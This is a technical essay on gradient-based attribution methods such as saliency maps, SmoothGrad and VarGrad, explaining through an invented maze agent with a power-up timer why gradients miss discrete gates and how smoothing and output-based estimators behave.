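# Gradient attribution when a model's behaviour depends on discrete state

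## What a gradient says about a discrete variable

Gradient attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input a score. The score is computed from the derivative of the output with respect to that input, which is roughly how fast the output changes when the input changes a little. The scores are also called saliency, and for images people usually draw them as a heat map. The method developed in image classification, where *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to deep networks. It suits images well enough because a pixel can get slightly brighter or darker.

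Many models also depend on quantities that change only in whole steps. A game program stores whole numbers such as lives left or frames remaining on a power-up, and an agent playing the game may do one thing while a counter is above zero and the opposite once it runs out. The derivative of the agent's output with respect to such a counter can correctly describe the effect of very small changes without showing that the behaviour reverses when the counter reaches zero.

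### Agents, scores and state

An agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment, such as a game. Its policy is the rule that maps the current situation to an action or to a probability for each action. A neural network policy typically outputs a score, or logit, for each action. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

Computing a gradient requires choosing which of these outputs to differentiate. The chosen action is a poor candidate because it is discrete. Almost all small changes to the input leave it the same, and the rest switch it to another action. Probabilities have a different drawback, since one action's probability can rise merely because another action's score fell. Simonyan and colleagues gave that reason for using raw class scores when they generated images typical of a class, and their saliency maps use the raw score too. Gradient maps for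 game-playing agents also differentiate the logits, with respect to a stack of recent screen images.

Game-state variables are the quantities the game program stores. An agent can receive them directly, as numbers, or only through the screen. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, represent the second case as a causal chain. A drawing function turns the state, which the player usually cannot inspect, into pixels, the network turns the pixels into logits, and the logits determine the action. A saliency map covers only the part of the chain from the pixels onward. This limits what it can show about discrete variables, because the drawing function often contains a switch of its own. Suppose a ghost is blue for as long as the player's power-up lasts. The screen then looks the same with 60 frames left as with one, and a strong gradient on the blue pixels doesn't show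 whether the agent responds to the power-up, to the ghost's position or to something else that changes the same pixels. A pixel gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the pixels that leaves the game state alone. Atrey and colleagues call such a change a distortion, and distinguish it from a change to the state itself, which the program then redraws.

### From a linear model to a local rate

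The reasoning behind saliency starts with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs and each weight measures how much its input counts, everywhere and for changes of any size. A deep network is not linear, so Simonyan and colleagues replaced it near one image with its first-order Taylor approximation, the linear function with the same value and slopes at that image. The slopes are the partial derivatives, and a single backward pass computes all of them. The saliency map keeps only the size of each derivative, not its sign.

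Multiplying the plain gradient by the size of a proposed change therefore gives the expected change in output. This prediction holds as long as the function is linear over that change, but the gradient alone does not determine how far the function stays linear.

A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the input's present value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference with two investments. Capital in ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. The two methods rank the investments in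 opposite orders, and both rankings are correct because the plain gradient measures how much another dollar in each would add, while gradient times input measures how much each contributed relative to investing nothing.

From here on, "saliency" means the plain gradient, as it does in most of the literature on images and games. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on explaining language models, calls the plain gradient "sensitivity" and reserves "saliency" for gradient times input and similar scores.

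### The power timer

Take an invented agent in a maze with one ghost. Let d be the distance to the ghost, from 0 to 10, and t the number of frames of power left. The agent's score for approaching the ghost is

f(d, t) = (2·1[t > 0] − 1)(10 − d)/10

where 1[t > 0] equals 1 if any power is left and 0 otherwise. The first bracket is therefore +1 with power and −1 without. With power, a near ghost is worth chasing and the score is positive. Without it the same ghost is a threat and the score is negative.

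At d = 4 and t = 60, the score is 0.6. The derivative with respect to d is −0.1, since each extra step of distance lowers the score by 0.1. The derivative with respect to t is 0, since 59 or 61 frames would give the same score. But setting t to 0 while keeping d at 4 lowers the score to −0.6.

| Change from d = 4, t = 60 | Change predicted by the gradient | Actual change in score |
|---|---|---|
| d becomes 2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
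| t becomes 30 | 0 | 0 |
| t becomes 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| d becomes 2 and t becomes 0 | +0.2 | −1.4 |

The timer acts as a gate that selects which computation runs, whereas an ordinary input adds an amount to the result. The gate's margin, which is how far the timer is from the value at which the gate switches, is 60 frames. Its jump, which is the change in output when it switches, is 1.2. The gradient contains neither number, and multiplying it by the input does not recover them. Gradient times input gives −0.4 for distance and 0 for the timer, because the timer's value of 60 is multiplied by a gradient of 0.

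The gate also affects the attribution score for distance, d. The derivative with respect to d is −0.1 while power remains and +0.1 at t = 0, because a more distant ghost is then less dangerous. The attribution is state-dependent in the sense that the sign of one variable's gradient depends on the value of another. Averaging signed gradients over a recording in which power is on half the time gives 0 for distance, although distance mattered in every frame. Taking absolute values first gives 0.1 but hides the change of sign.

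The gradient with respect to t can be zero even when the agent's behaviour depends on the timer. A second agent, whose score is (10 − d)/10 in every state, always chases and never uses the timer. At every state with power left, the two agents have the same score and the same gradient. Even exact derivatives at those states cannot distinguish them, although the first agent flees when the power ends.

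### Faithful to what?

Whether the gradient is wrong about the timer depends on which changes it is supposed to predict. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines an attribution's faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions (changes to the inputs or internals) and a tolerance. The first condition, agreement, is that the change implied by the scores matches the observed change, to within the tolerance, for every intervention in the family. The second, validity, is that the interventions produce situations of a kind the model was trained on, since otherwise the observed change may only reflect how the model behaves on nonsense.

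By this standard, the gradient at d = 4, t = 60 is perfectly faithful for moving the ghost while the timer stays at 60, and for any change to the timer that leaves at least one frame. If the family also includes setting the timer to zero, the gradient fails at any tolerance below 1.2. Readers who see an attribution described only as faithful should ask which interventions that covers.

A squared-error version of the same idea, called "infidelity", is widely used. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual change in output, over input changes drawn at random from a stated distribution. If a tenth of the draws set the timer to zero and the rest only move the ghost, the gradient's infidelity is a tenth of 1.2 squared, or 0.144. If no draw sets the timer to zero, the same attribution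 scores have an infidelity of 0.

Some experimental evidence suggests that it matters whether the attribution method matches the intervention. *FlyHack* (2026) studied a vision model built on the wiring of a fly's brain, scoring the model's connections by several attribution methods and comparing the scores with the effects of altering individual connections. The methods ranked the important connections highly regardless of which intervention was used to measure the effects, but the predicted effect sizes were meaningful only for the intervention that the attribution had been constructed for. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who only wants a ranking, although ranking doesn't help when an important variable's score is exactly zero.

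*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome of all. The two maze agents illustrate the difference. Anyone who has played this sort of game expects the timer to matter, so a heat map that highlights the timer will look right for both agents, though it is correct only for the agent that uses the timer. A map that leaves the timer dark will look wrong for both, even though it is correct for the agent that always chases.

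People do seem to make this mistake. Ancona and colleagues point out that judging maps by eye favours methods whose output matches the judge's expectations over methods that may reflect the network better. In a review of the literature on game-playing agents, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, across 11 papers, that rested on saliency maps. Only 3 of the claims came with any further experimental evidence.

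### Four kinds of switch

How badly the gradient does on a discrete variable depends on how the model computes the switch.

An exact step, like 1[t > 0], has derivative zero everywhere except at the step, where the derivative is undefined. The gradient for the timer is therefore zero whether 60 frames are left or one, so it does not show how close the gate is or how large the jump is.

A steep smooth gate replaces the step with an S-shaped curve, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − 0.5))), which climbs from 0 to 1 around t = 0.5 and does so faster for larger k. The derivative exists everywhere but is large only in a narrow band around t = 0.5. For the maze agent with this gate, k = 10 and d = 4, the derivative with respect to t peaks at 3 when t = 0.5 and falls to about 0.08 at t = 1. At t = 60 it is so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. None of these values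 is close to the jump of about 1.2. The timer also takes only whole values, so it is never at 0.5, where the gradient peaks.

This flattening is called saturation, and it can occur without a deliberate switch. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, while its derivative at x = 1 is only 0.034. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) formalised the objection as a requirement called Sensitivity(a). If an input and a reference input differ in one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this requirement wherever the function has levelled off at the input. For the maze agent, the reference input with t = 0 and d = 4 shows the violation.

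Many trained networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and its output is a linear function of the input within each region. The gradient therefore gives the exact effect of any change that stays inside the current region, but no information about neighbouring regions.

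*Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, works through the backward pass for a layer with incoming values 1, 0, −1 and −10 and gradients of 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 arriving from above. Only the first unit is active, so only the 0.4 continues downwards and the other three gradients become zero. An input therefore gets no credit through an inactive unit, however much that unit would contribute if it were active. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives a minimal case, a single unit computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2). When both inputs are 0, the sum is −2, so the output and both derivatives are 0. Yet raising x₁ to 3 raises the output to 1.

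ReLU units can reproduce the maze agent exactly. Let a = (10 − d)/10 and g = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1), which is 0 at t = 0, rises to 1 at t = 1 and stays there. Then ReLU(a + g − 1) − ReLU(a − g) equals f at every whole number of frames. At t = 60 its gradient is again −0.1 for distance and 0 for the timer. At t = 1 the input to one of the units is exactly zero, where a ReLU has no derivative and the software has to use a convention. Simonyan and colleagues let gradients through only where the input is strictly positive, which gives a derivative of 1 for the timer, while also letting them through at zero gives 0. Losing the last frame actually changes f by −1.2. A trained network would rarely have a kink at exactly a whole number, but hand-built test models often do.

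When a function is linear in each bit separately, its derivative with respect to a bit gives the exact effect of flipping that bit, because a straight line has the same slope over a change of any size. Suppose the game stores a single bit p, equal to 1 when power is on, in place of the timer. The score becomes (2p − 1)(10 − d)/10, and its derivative with respect to p at d = 4 is 1.2, which equals the jump. The agent behaves exactly as before, but the attribution has changed from 0 to 1.2 because the game's programmer stored the power-up differently.

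Such a gradient doesn't measure the effect of flipping several variables together. If we add a second power-up, q, and the agent chases when either is on, then 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) replaces p in the score. When both are on, the derivative for each is correctly 0, because switching off either one alone changes nothing, but switching off both lowers the score by 1.2. Ancona and colleagues prove a general result of this type. For gradient times input and the other methods they compare, the attributions in every group of inputs add up to the change in output from removing that whole group only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. Their intuition is that one number per input leaves too few degrees of freedom to record interactions.

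A network isn't necessarily linear in a variable just because the variable is a bit. ReLU(2p − 1) equals p at both 0 and 1, yet its derivative is 0 at p = 0 and 2 at p = 1, while flipping p changes the output by 1 in either direction. The derivative depends on what the network computes between 0 and 1, which training data containing only zeros and ones do not determine.

The same looseness can produce the opposite error, a nonzero gradient where there is no effect. If we add 0.1·sin(2πt) to the maze agent's score, the agent plays exactly as before because the extra term is zero at every whole number, but the derivative with respect to the timer is now about 0.63 at t = 60. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports this failure in a controlled comparison of two functions that agree on all the data but have different derivatives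 away from it. Plain saliency, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and two methods that sum gradients along a path all gave a nonzero score to a variable that had no influence on the output anywhere in the data.

### Noisy gradients and absent ones

People who complain that gradient maps are unreliable may mean either of two problems, and the existing fixes for one do not automatically solve the other.

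A noisy gradient is present but erratic. Adding a small ripple, 0.01·sin(100d), to the maze agent's score changes the score by at most 0.01, which is too little to notice in play. But the ripple's derivative swings between −1 and +1, ten times the size of the real effect of distance. The gradient for distance becomes about −0.63 at d = 4 and about +0.33 at d = 4.01. Real networks can behave similarly. The chapter *Saliency Maps* remarks that training rewards a network for correct answers, not for smooth gradients. Sarpong and Commey describe how gradients in deep networks resemble white noise more closely as depth increases, an effect they call shattering. In the ripple example, averaging the gradient over a range of nearby distances largely cancels the swings and leaves a value close to −0.1, the real effect of distance.

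When a gradient is absent, averaging over nearby inputs doesn't recover it, because the timer's derivative is 0 at 59, 60 and 61 frames. Sarpong and Commey therefore match the two defects with different remedies. For shattering, they average gradients over noise. For saturation, they sum gradients along a path from a baseline, a reference input where the variable had some other value. Whether either remedy works when the gate is an exact step is a harder question, since a derivative that is zero at almost every point adds nothing to an average or a sum.

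If the gradient scatters and changes sign when recomputed at a few neighbouring inputs, the problem is noise. If it stays at zero, either the model ignores the variable or the input is some distance from the gate's threshold. The chasing agent and the switching agent both have a steady zero gradient for the timer, and only a finite change large enough to cross the margin can distinguish them.

### Which case a trained network falls under

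A formula with 1[t > 0] in it is a switch by construction, whereas a trained network's weights only approximate switching, more or less sharply, and the network may switch at a different point from the one in the game's rules. An agent that has often died two steps short of a ghost might stop chasing at t = 12. It might also weigh the timer against the distance, and chase only when t exceeds five times d. The threshold is then 20 frames at d = 4 and 50 frames at d = 10. Distance is now both an ordinary input and part of the gate, and its gradient covers only its role as an ordinary input.

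Neither a network's architecture nor the definition of a gradient-based method is enough to tell how well its attributions will predict the effect of removing inputs. Ancona and colleagues measured how well summed attributions tracked the effect of removing groups of inputs, across a range of networks. On a very shallow network for classifying film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was near its maximum for almost every group size, because the network behaved almost linearly. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor even at predicting whether an input's effect was positive or negative.

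Madsen and colleagues object that a user given a finished model may be unable to assess how close to linear it is over the range of changes that matter, and so can't know whether its gradient is a usable proxy. This seems right for an image with thousands of pixels but too pessimistic for a single whole-number variable. With the ghost held at distance 4, one can run the network once for each timer value from 60 down to 0 and record the 61 scores. Two flat stretches with a drop between them indicate a gate, and the scores show both its margin and its jump. A steady slope means that the gradient was adequate. The agent also met these timer values in ordinary play, so the validity condition is largely satisfied, unlike for a derivative at 60, which depends on how the network responds to a fraction of a frame.

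Sweeping becomes difficult with several variables at once, whereas a gradient takes one backward pass however many there are. If the location of the gate depends on distance, the sweep has to cover both the timer and distance. With 61 timer values and 11 whole-number distances, that makes 671 runs, which a computer can still do easily. Five variables with 61 values each make more than 800 million combinations, and many of those will be states the game can never reach.

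## Averaging gradients over noise

Sweeping every combination of state variables soon takes too many runs, but anyone can run a model at a few dozen random points around the actual input. SmoothGrad does this with gradients. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced it in *SmoothGrad* (2017) as a way to clean up heat maps for image classifiers. The procedure adds random noise to every input, computes the gradient at the noisy copy, repeats this n times and averages the results:

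SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ)

Each εᵢ is an independent draw of Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The value of σ sets the size of the neighbourhood the average covers, while n only affects how closely the sample average matches the true one.

Smilkov and colleagues chose their settings by judging maps by eye. A σ of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave sharp maps that kept the structure of the image, and the maps hardly changed beyond n = 50. People still use these values; for example, Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use 10% noise and 50 copies to clean up maps that trace a prediction back to regions of the training images.

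The original rationale was that a network's derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, so a local average should mean more than the gradient at any one point. Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps between two images that people could not tell apart. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal. The researchers called their rationale a conjecture. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels might really matter to the network, and that noise might sharpen maps for some other reason, such as its effect on textures. Their evidence was a visual comparison across 200 random images, in which the smoothed maps looked more coherent than plain gradients.

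The rippled maze agent, with 0.01·sin(100d) added to its score, has this defect. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 on the distance is wide enough to cancel the ripple and leave the real effect of −0.1, but 50 copies are too few to measure it. The ripple's slope varies so much between copies that the average of 50 has a standard error of about 0.1, as large as the effect itself. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 5,000 copies. A map that looks stable at n = 50 may be accurate enough for a picture of a gazelle, but that does not guarantee that a number computed from 50 copies is accurate enough to quote.

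### The average gradient and the gradient of the average

Noise can also smooth the model itself. The smoothed function is the average output over noisy copies, F(x) = E[f(x + ε)], where E denotes the average over the noise. F has a gradient everywhere, even if f has steps in it, because moving x slightly only shifts the bell curve from which the copies come. Differentiating the bell curve instead of f gives

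∇F(x) = E[f(x + ε)·ε]/σ²

This formula needs only the model's outputs. If copies with a higher timer value tend to have higher scores, the product is positive on average and so is the gradient for the timer.

SmoothGrad estimates something else, E[∇f(x + ε)], the average of the model's own gradients. The two quantities are equal for a function without jumps whose slope stays bounded. For a function of one variable with a jump of size J at the point c, they differ by a single term:

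F′(x) = E[f′(x + ε)] + J·p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability density of the noisy copies at c. A random copy lands exactly on c with probability zero, so an average of gradients never includes the jump, however many copies go into it.

The consequences are best documented in robotics, where engineers can train a controller using a differentiable simulator, a physics program that computes derivatives along with outcomes. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) compared averaged gradients with the output-based formula for training controllers in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* They proved that the output-based estimate is correct on average even when the physics or the cost has jumps, but their proof for averaged gradients requires physics whose rate of change is bounded near every point and a cost with a continuous derivative.

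Their simplest counterexample is a step from 0 to 1. Every sampled gradient is 0, so the average is 0, although the smoothed step slopes upwards everywhere. The measured variance of the samples is also 0, so someone who judged the average's reliability by their spread would conclude that it was exact.

The same error ruined some of their optimisation runs. When the task was to throw a ball over a wall, optimising with averaged gradients made no progress from a flat region of the objective. When the task was to hit a pivoting bar with a ball, it moved the solution so far that the ball missed the bar. Optimising with the output-based estimate produced good solutions to both tasks. These experiments concern training, not explanation, but the averaged gradient that failed is the quantity SmoothGrad computes, with noise added to the controls instead of to an image.

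This contradicts Sarpong and Commey's claim that SmoothGrad, if it keeps the signs of the gradients, is the exact gradient of a smoothed model. They require f to be locally integrable, meaning that its integral over any bounded region is finite, and its gradient to grow no faster than a polynomial. A step function seems to meet these conditions, since its values are 0 and 1 and its gradient is 0 wherever it exists. Yet SmoothGrad gives 0 for the step function, while the smoothed step has a positive slope. Assuming that f is differentiable everywhere would fix the claim, but it would then not strictly cover ReLU networks, which have kinks. Requiring instead that f have a bounded rate of change near every point would cover ReLU networks but exclude step functions.

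Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, derive SmoothGrad as a random-sampling estimate of the smoothed network's gradient, and are more explicit about the assumptions required. Their lemma for moving the derivative inside the average assumes that the derivative of f exists. They then illustrate smoothing with a piecewise function they call noncontinuous, and the lemma does not hold at its break. SmoothGrad can safely be described as explaining a smoothed version of the model for an ordinary ReLU network, but that description is false for a game program or a hand-built agent that contains an exact step.

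### The power timer under noise

Suppose the maze agent is at d = 4 and t = 60, and we add noise only to the timer. The gradient for distance is −0.1 in every copy that still has power and +0.1 in every copy that does not. The gradient for the timer is 0 in all of them.

| σ (frames) | Copies without power | SmoothGrad, distance | SmoothGrad, timer | Gradient of smoothed function, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
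| 10 | about 1 in a billion | −0.100 | 0 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20 | 0.13% | −0.0997 | 0 | 0.00027 |
| 30 | 2.3% | −0.095 | 0 | 0.0022 |
| 60 | 16% | −0.068 | 0 | 0.0048 |
| 120 | 31% | −0.038 | 0 | 0.0035 |

SmoothGrad gives the timer a score of exactly 0 at every noise width. The gate affects only the score for distance, which shrinks from −0.1 to −0.068 at σ = 60 because 16% of the copies contribute the opposite sign. A reader who saw only these two scores would wrongly conclude that, for the agent at this state, the timer is irrelevant and distance matters less than the plain gradient suggested.

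The gradient of the smoothed function does respond to the timer. It equals the jump of 1.2 multiplied by the density of the noisy copies at the gate, and is largest when σ equals the margin of 60 frames. With less noise, too few copies reach the gate, and with more, they spread so widely that few are near it.

Even the peak value is hard to interpret as an effect size. Multiplying 0.0048 by the margin of 60 frames gives 0.29, only 24% of the actual jump, because smoothing turns the drop into a gentle slope hundreds of frames wide, and a straight line drawn from t = 60 captures only part of it. The value 0.0048 is correct for the smoothed function, but it should not be ranked directly against the −0.1 for distance, which measures a different kind of change in different units.

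At this width, fifty runs with the output-based formula estimate the value of 0.0048 with a standard error of about 0.0012, so the result is four standard errors from zero. Suh and colleagues subtract the output at the noise-free input before multiplying by the noise, which leaves the average unchanged and usually reduces its variance. Here the subtraction raises the standard error to 0.0017, but at σ = 20 it lowers the standard error from 0.0042 to 0.0010, which is still about four times the quantity being estimated. At σ = 10, no practical number of runs would be enough to detect the gate.

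### Steep slopes and small samples

A trained network rarely contains an exact step. If it computes the gate with a steep S-curve or a pair of ReLUs, its output is continuous and the average gradient does equal the gradient of the smoothed function. But this equality holds for an average over infinitely many noisy copies, and the average over 50 copies can be very far from that value.

The logistic gate with slope parameter k = 50 does most of its rising within a band 0.08 frames wide. With σ = 60, about one noisy copy in 3,100 lands in that band, so a typical set of 50 misses it and SmoothGrad's estimate for the timer is practically zero. When a copy lands in the middle of the band, its derivative is about 15 and the average over 50 copies is about 0.3, roughly sixty times too large. SmoothGrad would need about 32,000 gradients to match the precision of 50 runs of the output-based formula.

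The output of the agent's ReLU version rises less abruptly, over the whole frame between t = 0 and t = 1. About one noisy copy in 250 falls in that interval, so a SmoothGrad score from 50 copies is still exactly zero about 82% of the time and at least four times too large otherwise.

Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias", meaning that the samples are very likely to cluster tightly around a value far from the true average. Their minimal example is a random number that equals 1/β with small probability β and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1, but nearly every sample is 0, so the measured variance is usually 0 too. They found the same pattern in simulated friction, where programs replace an abrupt change of force with a narrow ramp. As the ramp narrows, the true variance of the gradients grows without limit, while the variance measured in a small sample goes to zero.

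In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) propose a test that can detect the problem by comparing the variance of the outputs with the variance of the gradients. For a quadratic function under Gaussian noise, the gradient variance equals twice the output variance divided by σ², minus twice the squared average gradient. If the measured gradient variance is well below this value, something abrupt has changed the outputs without showing up in the gradients. Their version of the test lowers the required value by multiplying the output term by 0.7, and adds an allowance for sampling error.

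For the maze agent at σ = 60, the output variance is about 0.19, which implies a gradient variance of at least 0.00007. The observed gradient variance is 0, so the test correctly flags the timer. But the test works only if some copies cross the gate. At σ = 30, all 50 copies stay on the powered side about a third of the time, which makes both variances 0. At σ = 10 this almost always happens, and the test does not flag the timer.

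It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Onoda and colleagues also trained controllers on standard robotics tasks, and got good results by weighting the two kinds of estimate according to their variance, without detecting jumps. They concluded that empirical bias played a minimal role in those tasks. A walking robot makes and breaks contact many times in an episode, and a small error at each contact may be tolerable when training needs only a good direction on average. An explanation of one decision does not average over many such events, so if the decision depends on a single gate, missing that gate makes the explanation wrong.

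### Noise made of bit flips

Gaussian noise is an odd choice for a binary variable. The natural alternative is to flip each bit at random with some small probability p and average the gradient over the resulting states. This keeps every bit at a legal value, but its effect on the scores depends on how the bits combine.

Averaging works badly for a parity function. Suppose k bits are coded as +1 or −1 and the output is their product, so flipping any one bit reverses the output. The derivative with respect to a bit is the product of the others, which has size 1 in every state. In the noisy copies, each of the other bits has the wrong sign with probability p, which multiplies the average by 1 − 2p per bit. The averaged derivative is therefore (1 − 2p)^(k−1) times the true one. With p = 0.1, that factor is 0.41 for five bits and 0.014 for twenty.

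Each bit still reverses the output whatever the values of the others, so its real influence has not changed. The averaged gradient is smaller because positive and negative effects cancel. This can change the ranking of the bits as well as the size of their attributions. If the model also adds 0.5 times a sixth bit, the plain gradient correctly ranks the five parity bits (1 each) above the sixth (0.5), but the averaged gradient ranks them below it.

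The gradient of the smoothed function is smaller still, at (1 − 2p)^k, or 0.33 for five bits, because it includes the chance that the noise flips the bit whose effect we are measuring. So the average gradient and the gradient of the smoothed function can differ for discrete noise even when the formula for f has no jump.

In other circuits, bit flips help. Suppose the agent chases when either of two power-ups is on. When both are on, the plain gradient for each is 0. If the noise switches the other power-up off in a tenth of the copies, the averaged gradient for each becomes 0.12, a tenth of the jump, because those copies are states where one power-up alone determines whether the agent chases. Whether this is a better explanation depends on whether the reader wants to know about this state or about states like it.

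### States that the game cannot produce

At σ = 60, every noisy copy that crosses the maze agent's gate has a negative timer, and almost every copy has a timer that isn't a whole number of frames. The formula for f gives sensible outputs for these values. But a trained network was never trained on a timer of −40, so its output there depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

The same thing happens with images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) notes that SmoothGrad pushes many pixels outside the range of valid values, and attributes much of the noise left in smoothed maps to these samples. It measures this "inherent noise" by the probability of leaving the valid range, and found values as high as 12.62%. Pixels can be clipped, but game-state variables also have to be consistent with one another, and independent noise can produce a power-up that is on with no time left, or a player in the middle of a wall.

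Noise on the screen only distorts the pixels, so it never produces the ghost that the game draws when the power runs out, however large σ is.

With the output-based formula, the timer can be kept valid by rounding each noisy value to a whole number and raising negative values to zero before the model reads it. The formula remains exact because these steps become part of the function being smoothed. Discarding invalid copies and drawing new ones makes the formula incorrect, because the noise is then no longer Gaussian. Rounding does not work for averaged gradients, because it is a step function whose derivative is zero between steps, so differentiating through it makes the timer's gradient zero.

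### Absolute values, squares and variances

The name SmoothGrad refers to several different quantities. The original paper's formula averages signed gradients. Sarpong and Commey define the method with absolute values inside the average, and note that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the public SmoothGrad code squares each gradient before averaging by default, a variant the original paper never describes, and calls this SmoothGrad-Squared. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses the name SmoothGrad-Squared for the square of the finished average. The related method VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean.

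The maze agent with σ = 60 on the timer shows how far these can diverge.

| Quantity | Distance | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of signed gradients | −0.068 | 0 |
| Average of absolute values | 0.1 | 0 |
| Square of the average | 0.0047 | 0 |
| Average of the squares | 0.01 | 0 |
| Variance (VarGrad) | 0.0053 | 0 |

None of them gives the timer a nonzero attribution, because every gradient they use for it is 0. They differ on distance, where absolute values and squares keep opposite signs from cancelling but hide the change of direction.

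VarGrad's value for distance is the easiest to misread. The variance of 0.0053 comes entirely from the timer, which leaves some copies with power and others without, but the map would show it at the distance variable. If we add the noise to distance instead, the variance is 0, because the score is linear in distance while power lasts. VarGrad therefore assigns 0 to any input whose effect is constant, however large that effect is. A nonzero value shows that an input's effect changes somewhere in the neighbourhood, but not which variable changes it.

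The average of the squared gradients equals the square of their average plus their variance (in the table, 0.0047 + 0.0053 = 0.01). SmoothGrad-Squared, as Hooker and colleagues define it, therefore mixes an input's average effect with how much that effect varies under noise.

### What experiments on image networks found

More reproducible maps are the best-supported benefit of smoothing. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) trained two copies of ResNet50 on separate halves of a large image collection, 500,000 images each, and compared their maps for the same test pictures. They smoothed over 100 noisy copies of each picture, with noise of 15% of the pixel range. Smoothing raised the maps' structural similarity (1 for identical images) from 0.163 to 0.227. It also doubled the overlap between the maps' 500 highest-scoring pixels (pixels in both sets divided by pixels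 in either) from 0.061 to 0.122.

The improvement held for most other sources of variation. Between two ResNet50 networks with different training recipes, the overlap rose from 0.050 to 0.092, and between a ResNet50 and Swin-T, a transformer, it rose from 0.025 to 0.068. The overlaps were still low, however. An overlap of 0.122 means that the two networks agree on only about a fifth of their top 500 pixels. Perhaps the networks do rely on different pixels. In that case, a map may describe one network well, but it is a poor guide to the subject matter of the images.

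Ye and Farnia say that smoothing reduces "fidelity", by which they mean closeness to the unsmoothed gradient. They prove that an upper bound on the difference between the smoothed and unsmoothed gradients grows in proportion to σ, while their bound on the instability shrinks. Their measurements on two image collections follow both trends. Fidelity in this sense is narrower than faithfulness to the effects of an intervention. SmoothGrad has perfect fidelity for the maze timer, because both gradients are 0. Conversely, when the unsmoothed gradient is full of ripples, smoothing is meant to move away from it. Ye and Farnia's theory also assumes that the network's activation functions never have a slope above 1, which excludes exact steps.

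*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares smoothed and plain gradients using tests that change the input. It applies them to ViT-B/16, an image transformer, on 565 test images from 50 classes. A search on separate validation images set SmoothGrad's noise to 20% of the input range, with 50 noisy copies of each image.

| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution on the object (higher is better) | 0.411 | 0.517 |
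| Highest-scoring pixel lies on the object (higher is better) | 0.361 | 0.706 |
| Pixel flipping, first 20% of flips (lower is better) | 8.08 | 7.02 |
| Average change of the map under small input changes (lower is better) | 0.922 | 0.468 |
| Seconds per image | 0.02 | 1.12 |

Pixel flipping removes pixels in order of their scores and measures how quickly the network's output falls, so it comes closest to testing whether the attribution predicts anything. SmoothGrad's advantage on this measure is well outside the 95% intervals, although a method designed for transformers did better still, at 6.43. The two measures of attention to the object score how well the map matches a human-drawn outline, which the network may have no reason to follow. SmoothGrad was almost certain to do well on the last measure of quality, because averaging over noisy inputs makes a map less sensitive to noise in the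 input.

An older result suggests the opposite. Hooker and colleagues objected that removing pixels produces images unlike any in training, so a network may fail because the image is strange rather than because it lost important information. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), replaces the pixels with the highest attribution scores in every training and test image with an average colour, trains new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. If the attribution is good, accuracy should fall steeply.

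The objection was well founded. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, a ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a model retrained on the altered images still reached 63.53%. They then tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three image datasets, with five training runs for every setting. Plain gradients and the other basic methods did no better than random scores. SmoothGrad with 15 noisy copies of each image did worse than a single gradient, although it needed more computation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than both a single gradient and random scores.

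The two studies don't establish why SmoothGrad beats the plain gradient in pixel flipping but loses to it under retraining. They differ in the network, the number of copies and whether they retrain. Cancellation of signs could explain some of the gap within ROAR, since both successful variants avoid it. The tests also measure different things. ROAR measures whether the removed pixels held information that a new network cannot find elsewhere, which gives little direct evidence of which pixels the original network used. If we erased the timer bar from the maze screen, a new agent could learn to use the ghost's colour instead and play just as well, even if the old agent had depended on the bar. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels.

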